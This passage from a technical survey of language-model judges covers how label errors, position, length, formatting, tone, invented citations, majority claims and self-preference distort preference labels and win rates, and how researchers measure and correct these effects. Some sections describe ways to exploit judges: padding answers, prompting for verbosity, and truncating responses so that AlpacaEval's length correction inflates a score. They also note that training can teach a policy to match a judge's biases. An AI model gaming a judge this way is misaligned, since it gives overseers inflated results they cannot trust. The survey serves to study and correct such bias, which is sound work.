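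Landesberg measured accuracy directly, using reference scores for responses written mainly by Llama models. GPT-5 picked the better response in 66.3% of pairs with a small quality gap and in 94.1% of those with a large one. The correlation between its individual scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and GPT-5 could tell which prompts those were. Overall correlation can therefore overstate how useful a judge is for preference training, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

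Errors on close pairs also do less harm, because under the Bradley-Terry model reversing a label changes the log-likelihood of the data by the gap between the two hidden scores, which is small for close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on distant pairs recovered the true ranking much less accurately. In tests with real judges on school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the two texts swapped positions on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the most distant quarter. Across all judges, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking accuracy well, while consistency on close pairs did not.

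A judge can be useful even if it cannot separate responses of similar quality. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two open models of 20 and 30 billion parameters chose among several samples from one fixed policy on open-ended tasks. Their choices beat a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four samples and 17.2 points with forty. Larger sets of samples probably contain a few responses that stand out clearly. Close pairs are a problem when the judge always breaks near-ties in the same way, for instance by choosing the longer answer.

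### What errors do to the label

Let P be the probability that people prefer response A to response B. Suppose the judge reverses each true label with probability e, whichever response won. A then gets the label either because people prefer A and the judge is right, or because they prefer B and the judge is wrong:

observed preference = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. The better response still wins most of the time, but the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. As long as e is below one half, random errors weaken the observed preference without reversing it. In this example, telling the preference apart from a tie takes roughly three times as many comparisons. If e reaches one half, the observed preference is always 0.5 and the labels contain no information.

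A developer who knew e could undo the damage, since (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 0.8. But no single value of e fits every pair, because judges make more mistakes when the responses are close. The errors may also favour one kind of response. If the judge reverses a true win for A with probability a and a true win for B with probability b, the formula becomes:

observed preference for A = (1 − a)P + b(1 − P)

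Suppose 60% of people prefer a plain account of why the sky is blue to a charming but false story about the sea. A judge biased towards charming responses mislabels 30% of the comparisons where people prefer the plain account, but only 5% of those where they prefer the story. The plain account then gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.44 of the labels, so the story becomes the preferred response. The judge is wrong on 20% of labels overall, but if those errors had been random, the plain account would have kept its majority, with 56%. More labels from the same judge would not restore that majority, and later rounds of training can amplify the error.

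Accuracy and kappa do not show whether a judge wrongly fails answers more often than it wrongly passes them. In *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5.4, but it wrongly failed an answer more than three times as often as it wrongly passed one. GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced, at 1.3 to 1, and the researchers chose it as their judge partly for that reason.

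### Correcting judge results with human labels

A small human-labelled sample can reveal a judge's average bias. Suppose a judge gives a new policy a win rate of 70% over 10,000 comparisons with its predecessor. People label 200 further comparisons, on which the judge finds a win rate of 71% and people find 62%. The judge appears to be 9 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 61%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*:

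estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human label − judge label) on the small sample

The result is unbiased if both samples are random, however bad the judge is. Its variance is approximately

Var(judge label) / N + Var(human label − judge label) / n

where N is the number of judge labels in the large sample and n the number of human labels. A large N makes the first term tiny. The other term depends on n, and cheap judge labels cannot reduce it.

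Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this can save little. The best version of the method weights the judge's labels by how well they track the human ones. It makes n human labels worth at most n / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets. For yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. In the example, if the judge and people disagree on 20% of the comparisons, ρ² is about 0.32, and the 200 human labels are worth nearly 300.

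The main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Even unlimited judge labels can then at best double the value of the human labels. In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of hard verdicts helped a little.

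Dorner and colleagues also showed why high agreement is not enough without a correction. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of cases could misstate a model's score by 15 points in either direction and, in the worst case, rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 30 points. The risk is greatest for models that are better than the judge. If a model answers correctly where the judge would have been wrong, the judge marks it down, so a model's score can fall as it improves. When Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of MMLU questions, supplied the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably.

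The limit is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the greatest possible gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A specialised judge with plenty of training data might achieve this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of responses.

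All these methods correct an average, such as a win rate, but do not identify which training pairs have the wrong label. To correct individual labels, a developer has to know what causes the errors, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that a judge's comparisons alone cannot determine this. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may be biased towards length, and the verdicts would look the same either way. A statistical model fitted to those verdicts can separate the two explanations only through its assumptions. The paper proposes either testing the assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task, or showing the judge paired versions of a response designed to isolate the suspected bias.

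## Position, length and style biases

To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of a comparison that should not affect the verdict, then count how often the verdict changes. The feature may be the order of the responses, the length or formatting of one of them, or a remark about what other people think. Some judges change their verdicts even when given the same prompt twice, so careful researchers also measure how often this happens.

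### Position

A judge has position bias if it favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran an early test with answers to 80 questions. They compared Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT and with the weaker Alpaca-13B, showing each pair of answers in both orders:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate, shown first | Vicuna's win rate, shown second | Contradictory verdicts |
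|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Swapping the answers often reversed GPT-4's verdict when its scores for them differed by a point or less, but seldom did so when the scores differed by three or more.

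In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Shi, Ma and colleagues checked whether such reversals were just random variation. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its usual answer 97% of the time when a prompt was repeated, but chose the same winner only 82% of the time when the responses were swapped. Across 15 judges, the quality gap between the responses strongly affected consistency, while length hardly mattered. The direction of the bias could change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second response on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. With three candidates instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 70% to 34%, partly because a verdict had to stay the same across three orders to count as consistent.

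Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, so repeatability is not evidence that a judge is fair.

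A judge can score low on this measure and still contradict itself often. If it chooses the first response in both orders on ten pairs and the second in both orders on ten others, its net bias is zero, yet all 20 verdicts depend on position. Counting reversals avoids this problem. The median judge tested by Norman and colleagues reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Small models can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found contradictions on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

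A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from neutral on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

The usual correction, used by Zheng and colleagues, is to judge every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Suppose a judge chooses the better response in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, chooses the worse one in both orders on 10, and contradicts itself on 20. Judging each pair once, in random order, would give 100 labels with about 20 errors. Judging both orders and dropping the ties gives 80 labels with 10 errors, so the error rate falls from about 20% to 12.5%. This requires twice as many queries and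 discards a fifth of the training pairs, probably mostly pairs whose responses are close in quality.

The losses can be greater in practice. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the rule produced ties on 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's MT-Bench comparisons. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, the rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% because every tie counts as an error. A prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's ties on MT-Bench to 12.5%.

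Averaging scores over both orders avoids many of these ties. Wang, Li and colleagues combined this averaging with repeated sampling and an instruction to explain before scoring, which raised GPT-4's agreement with human annotators from 52.7% to 62.5%. But taking six samples in a single order cost the same and reached 60.9%, so using both orders accounted for little of the gain.

Randomising the order takes even less compute. It leaves the errors in the labels but spreads them evenly across both responses, so position adds noise rather than bias.

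Scoring responses one at a time doesn't completely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options and criteria in a rubric also affects the result. Averaging over several orders reduces this effect but again requires more queries.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing. It is harder to isolate than position bias because lengthening a response also changes its content. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing lists by repeating the items in different words. Their judges rated two identical answers as a tie but still preferred some of the padded answers to the originals.

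Soumik ran a larger test in 2026, using 50 pairs in which one answer was a version of the other expanded to nearly three times its length without new facts. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. In the table, +1 means that the judge always chose the longer or formatted version, −1 that it always chose the other, and 0 that it had no overall preference:

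| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and only 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left the answers at their original lengths, used a single prompt, and suppressed built-in reasoning in models that have it. A correlation this close to zero is still odd, because fuller answers are often better and an unbiased judge should favour them somewhat. Soumik's test is better evidence because it changed length deliberately, though one model wrote all the padding.

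Reward models can be biased towards either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared their accuracy on grade-school maths problems when the correct solution was the verbose one and when it was the concise one. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller network, scored 84% and 50% respectively. An 8B model from AllenAI had the opposite bias, scoring 56% and 81%. Cancelling the length signal inside the AllenAI model raised its lower score to 76%. The same correction reduced DeBERTa's scores to 47% and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so it had apparently relied almost entirely on length.

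A longer answer may also win because it is better. An explanation of why the sky is blue is longer if it also covers red sunsets, and many readers would want that. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that divides a response's win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. In that research, longer responses won mainly because they contained more information. But the paper also reports that GPT-4 judges preferred long answers even when the answers were wrong.

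### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as its opponent's. On AlpacaEval, each model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The evaluator returns the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

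The correction fits a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences:

P(m beats b) = σ( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here m is the new model, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The formula has three parts:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- **Length:** ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off towards 1, so the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred.
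- **Instruction:** γₓ measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They hold these estimates fixed and fit the remaining parameters separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculate the win probability for every instruction and average the results.

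Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and the new model's responses are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of σ(0.76), about 68%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. The corrected figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance. Claude 3 Opus's win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model trained with DPO on PairRM's labels wrote responses nearly twice as long, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

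The regression makes two strong assumptions. The first is that, for a given model, length has the same effect on every instruction, whether the task is an essay or a request for one fact. The second is that the whole length term is bias. If a model writes more only when it has something useful to add, the correction removes credit for useful content.

A developer can exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses down to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the corrected win rate rose to 25.9% even though the raw rate was 3.7%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Like the corrections based on human labels, the method adjusts only an average, not individual training labels.

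### Formatting and tone

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content. Formatting can make text easier to read, so Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the pairs for comparison. The people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, GPT-4o 53%, and the other four models between 73% and 97%. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the people and most of the models is large.

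Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the formatting before judging would work better for simple prose, but it would also remove something useful from an answer that needs a table or a code block.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) tested the effect of tone by having a model rewrite one answer in emotional language while keeping its meaning. On factual questions, the six judges repeated their verdicts at least 97% of the time when the answers were unchanged, but the emotional rewrite changed 20% to 35% of verdicts. Emotional language generally counted against the answer, fearful language the most and cheerful language the least. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) repeated these tests on newer judges. It found a bias related to sentiment in all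 eight of the typed decision models it examined, which are a cheaper alternative to prompted language models.

Ye and colleagues did not test a confident tone separately, so their results on emotion do not show whether a judge rewards an answer for sounding certain.

### Authority and majority opinion

Ye and colleagues also added an invented citation to an answer, or told the judge that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same on preference data:

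| Judge | Same prompt again | Invented citation | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 61.0% |

The first column is the baseline for the others. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts after the citation and 14% without one, so the citation had almost no measurable effect on it. The majority claim affected all four judges. Invented books and quotations generally had more influence than invented web addresses.

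Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) found even larger majority effects in some earlier models in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They told judges that 85% of people believed one system was better, then counted how often a judge chose that system in both presentation orders, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. ChatGPT did this in 86% of comparisons, GPT-4 in none, and people in 47%. People are therefore susceptible too, so a judge that matches human votes could still have this bias.

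Longer reasoning did not at first make judges unbiased. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 lost much of its accuracy when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to a majority. Its written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then shifted towards the supposed consensus. Reasoning models were less biased than ordinary models on factual questions, but not on questions of preference.

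The majority effect has since weakened, but the authority effect has not. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* subtracted chance changes in verdicts and counted a bias only if the remaining changes clearly exceeded 5 in 100 verdicts. By this measure, majority claims biased none of its five language model judges from 2026 and one of its two from 2024, while invented citations biased three of the five newer judges and both older ones. When the citation supported the better answer, all five newer judges exceeded the threshold. Some may have detected that the source was fake and marked the answer down, which would be reasonable.

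A developer can leave claims about majority opinion out of a judge prompt, but citations are part of the answer, and deleting them would penalise responses that cite real sources. Checking each source would be fairer, but it requires a judge that can look up references.

### When every candidate comes from the same policy

On-policy sampling leaves most of these biases in place. Position bias can be as strong as usual, and it may decide more verdicts because samples from one policy are often close in quality. Length, formatting and tone probably vary less within one policy than between models, but even small differences can decide a close comparison. An invented source that appears in only one sample can also sway the judge. The exception is outside cues, such as model names and claimed majorities, which the developer can keep out of the prompt, though a response can still claim that "most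 experts agree".

Training can teach the policy to match a judge's length and style preferences. It can't do the same for position if responses are shown in random order, because a response's content then has no effect on where it appears. If the judge favours longer answers, more bullet points or more citations, the preference pairs make these more common in the next round's candidates. Response length did grow in several self-play runs. Keeping only pairs of similar length would weaken the incentive to write more, but it would also discard pairs in which the longer answer was better.

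## Measuring self-preference apart from quality

A judge that chooses its own answer in 84 of 100 comparisons may be biased, or it may have written the better answer most of the time. Researchers can't tell which from the win rate alone, and early studies that relied on it made strong models look biased partly because they wrote well. Self-preference is *legitimate* when the judge's own answer is better and *harmful* when it is worse. To tell the two apart, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

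Different measures can give very different impressions of the same judge. Suppose a judge compares 100 of its answers with another model's:

| | Judge chose its own | Judge chose the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Other answer is better | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The judge chose its own answer 84 times and was right in 72 of them, so 86% of its self-preference is legitimate. When its own answer was worse, it still chose that answer 12 times out of 20, a harmful rate of 60%. Overall, it gave itself 84 wins, only 4 points more than the 80 it should have received.

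### Tasks with a known answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions that a program can grade. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven opponents, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 maths problems), MMLU (1,000 sampled questions) and MBPP+ (short Python programs, checked by running them). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

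Two of the measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct:

legitimate share = correct own answers chosen / all own answers chosen

harmful rate = wrong own answers chosen / all wrong own answers

The researchers calculated each figure separately for every opponent and then averaged the seven results. The table shows five of the judges:

| Judge | MATH500: legitimate / harmful | MMLU: legitimate / harmful | MBPP+: legitimate / harmful |
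|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% / 32.7% | 33.3% / 30.1% | 53.4% / 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% / 56.9% | 69.4% / 63.6% | 77.2% / 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% / 63.6% | 69.1% / 46.9% | 86.8% / 39.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% / 34.3% | 88.8% / 73.4% | 81.0% / 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% / 86.2% | 84.1% / 73.5% | 85.1% / 62.7% |

On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker one is right. Across the judges, this second, harmful rate rose with the judge's ability to solve the problems on MATH500 and MMLU, and less clearly on MBPP+.

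The 86% figure is based on few errors. It is an unweighted average of 100% against five opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. Most of the 100% figures come from weak opponents, which rarely solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, yet each counts as much as the GPT-4o figure. The tables also seem to treat ties differently. For Qwen2.5-3B against Mistral-7B on MATH500, they list a legitimate share of 100%, which would mean no harmful choices, but also a harmful rate of 71.4%. The two measures therefore can't be combined to recover the underlying counts.

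Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that better solvers were better judges. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. However, every pair contained one of the judge's own answers, so part of this correlation is automatic. A judge that always chose its own answer would be right whenever that answer was the correct one, so its judging accuracy and legitimate share would both rise with its solving ability, even though its harmful rate would be 100%.

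A strong judge's preference for its own answers is least reliable when its opponent is also strong. Against GPT-4o, the legitimate share for Qwen2.5-72B was 87.2% on MATH500 but only 45.0% on MMLU and 40.0% on MBPP+, so on the last two benchmarks it was wrong most of the times it chose its own answer. The conclusion that strong judges favour themselves mostly for good reason therefore depends on how many weak opponents they face.

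### A panel of independent judges

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three other models as a "gold judgment": GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three belongs to the same family as the main judges under test. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own, the Bradley-Terry model gives:

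DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

DBG, the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. The invented judge above would score 84 − 80 = 4 points if the panel were always right.

The experiments used 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval, from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and from a set of German texts for translation into English. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. The panel gave the same answers a win rate of 54.5%, so the DBG score is −2.2 points, and Qwen's preference for its own answers is not evidence of favouritism.

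Small judges had much higher self-preference scores. When paired with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. Post-training did not generally increase the bias, and in one comparison it cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 25.6 points to 0.2.

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but guessing could explain the smallest model's score. A judge that guessed at random would give itself a win rate of 50%. If the panel gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a win rate of about 8% against a model 140 times its size, random guessing would produce almost exactly the reported score. In that case, a judge that couldn't tell good answers from bad would appear to have a strong self-preference.

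The scores near zero are also uncertain. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a score of 2.1 could easily be chance. To check the panel, human annotators compared two Llama models' answers to 100 prompts. The larger model's win rate was 66% with the panel and 63% with the annotators, but they picked the same winner on only 74 prompts. The win rates were close because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

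### Another model's wrong answer

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it wrote that answer, or because it can't judge answers to a problem it couldn't solve. An answer key can't show which explanation is right, because every pair includes the judge's own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They kept the question and the opponent's better answer, but replaced the judge's losing answer with a third model's losing answer. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of being better and the third model's wrong answer a 45% chance, only the 15-point difference can count as self-preference, because the other 45 points would have been there whoever wrote the answer.

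They start from a formula for the net excess:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. It is the harmful rate again, measured with probabilities instead of verdicts. LSP is the same average for comparisons in which the judge's answer is better. The invented judge has an Acc of 0.8, an ILSP of 0.6 and an LSP of 0.9:

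0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04

The 8 deserved wins that the judge denied itself partly offset the 12 undeserved wins. The two can also cancel completely. If a judge's own answer were better 80% of the time, and it voted for itself 80% of the time whichever answer was better, its bias would be 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The DBG score estimates this same net figure, so it can be near zero even when the harmful rate is very high.

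Roytburg and colleagues therefore applied their control only to ILSP. They reproduced four earlier studies, including both of those described above, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. They report a headline figure of 89.6% but describe it in two incompatible ways. The abstract links it to the results that remain statistically significant, while the introduction presents it as the share of measured self-preference that the control explains.

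The results by judge support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarisation, the control's percentage reductions in ILSP averaged 89.6%. Some reductions exceeded 100% because the judge favoured the other model's wrong answer over its own, and capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Across the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own losing answers an average probability of 39%, only about 5 points more than they gave other models' losing answers. Including summarisation, ILSP remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations.

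That average conceals large differences. The table gives ILSP before the control, followed by the surplus that remained after it:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% → −1.5 | 53.9% → 2.8 | 50.1% → −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 9.4 | 52.8% → 10.3 | 45.0% → 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% → 12.4 | 67.6% → 17.1 | 15.3% → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% → 20.0 | 62.0% → 19.3 | 25.8% → 10.3 |
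| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% → −4.7 | 35.5% → 0.3 | 29.6% → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% → −3.8 | 65.4% → 23.3 | 38.7% → 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% → 1.4 | 43.2% → 0.9 | 41.0% → 8.4 |

Qwen2.5-72B's harmful self-preference rate on MATH500 was 86% in the original study and 54% in the later one, mainly because the two papers average differently and the later one uses probabilities. About 20 percentage points of the 54% remain after the control, but that estimate is based on only 20 wrong answers.

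The control also reverses the apparent effect of size on AlpacaEval. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges against Llama-3.1-70B, using the responses and panel verdicts from *Beyond the Surface*:

| Qwen2.5 judge | ILSP | Surplus after the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

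The smallest judge chose almost at random and treated its own losing answers the same as other models'. Larger judges chose their own losing answers less often, but whether they had written a losing answer made more difference to how often they chose it.

Even with this control, some of the surplus could come from consistent error. A judge that makes a mistake in a maths problem may repeat it when checking the solution, and then prefer its own wrong answer to another model's different wrong answer because it agrees with the result. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the comparison to third-party answers that had reached the same wrong result as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable datasets, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. Using only the two models closest to it in accuracy also gave 7.9. For Llama-3.3-70B, the surplus was 4.4 points with every available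 answer, 13.5 with matching errors and 2.1 with the two closest models. The largest Qwen judge still seems to have some preference for its own text, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Answers of equal quality

A fair judge has no reason to favour either of two equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of equally good answers for 20 models, most of them newer than those in the other three studies. Each model answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

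The measure of bias is a difference between two rates:

β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is the share of equal pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders. The baseline ρ₀ is the share of equal pairs written by two other models in which the judge chose a designated target answer in both orders. The researchers also tested each judge on 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, to check that it could recognise a clearly better answer.

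| Judge | Chose its own (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias (β), in points | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +18.1 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
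| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0% | 41.5% | +9.5 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 | 85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 3.0% | 8.2% | −5.2 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | 55% |
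| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 | 51% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. Skill at recognising the better answer did not predict fairness. Of the 13 judges that were right on at least 80% of the clear pairs, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were within 8 points either way.

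The test itself may explain some of the weak results. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking are strong reasoning models, yet they did little better than chance on the clear pairs. The prompt asked for only one letter, which may not suit models that normally reason at length. Llama-3.2-3B's lack of bias is also uninformative, since it almost always changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues claim. They argue that subtracting it removes general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. The calculation counts every third-party pair twice, once with each answer as the target, and a judge whose verdict is consistent chooses the target in exactly one of the two cases. The baseline therefore equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the reason for those verdicts. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and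 always writes the longest would score 100% on its own pairs and 50% on the others, giving a measured bias of 50 points even though authorship played no part in its choices.

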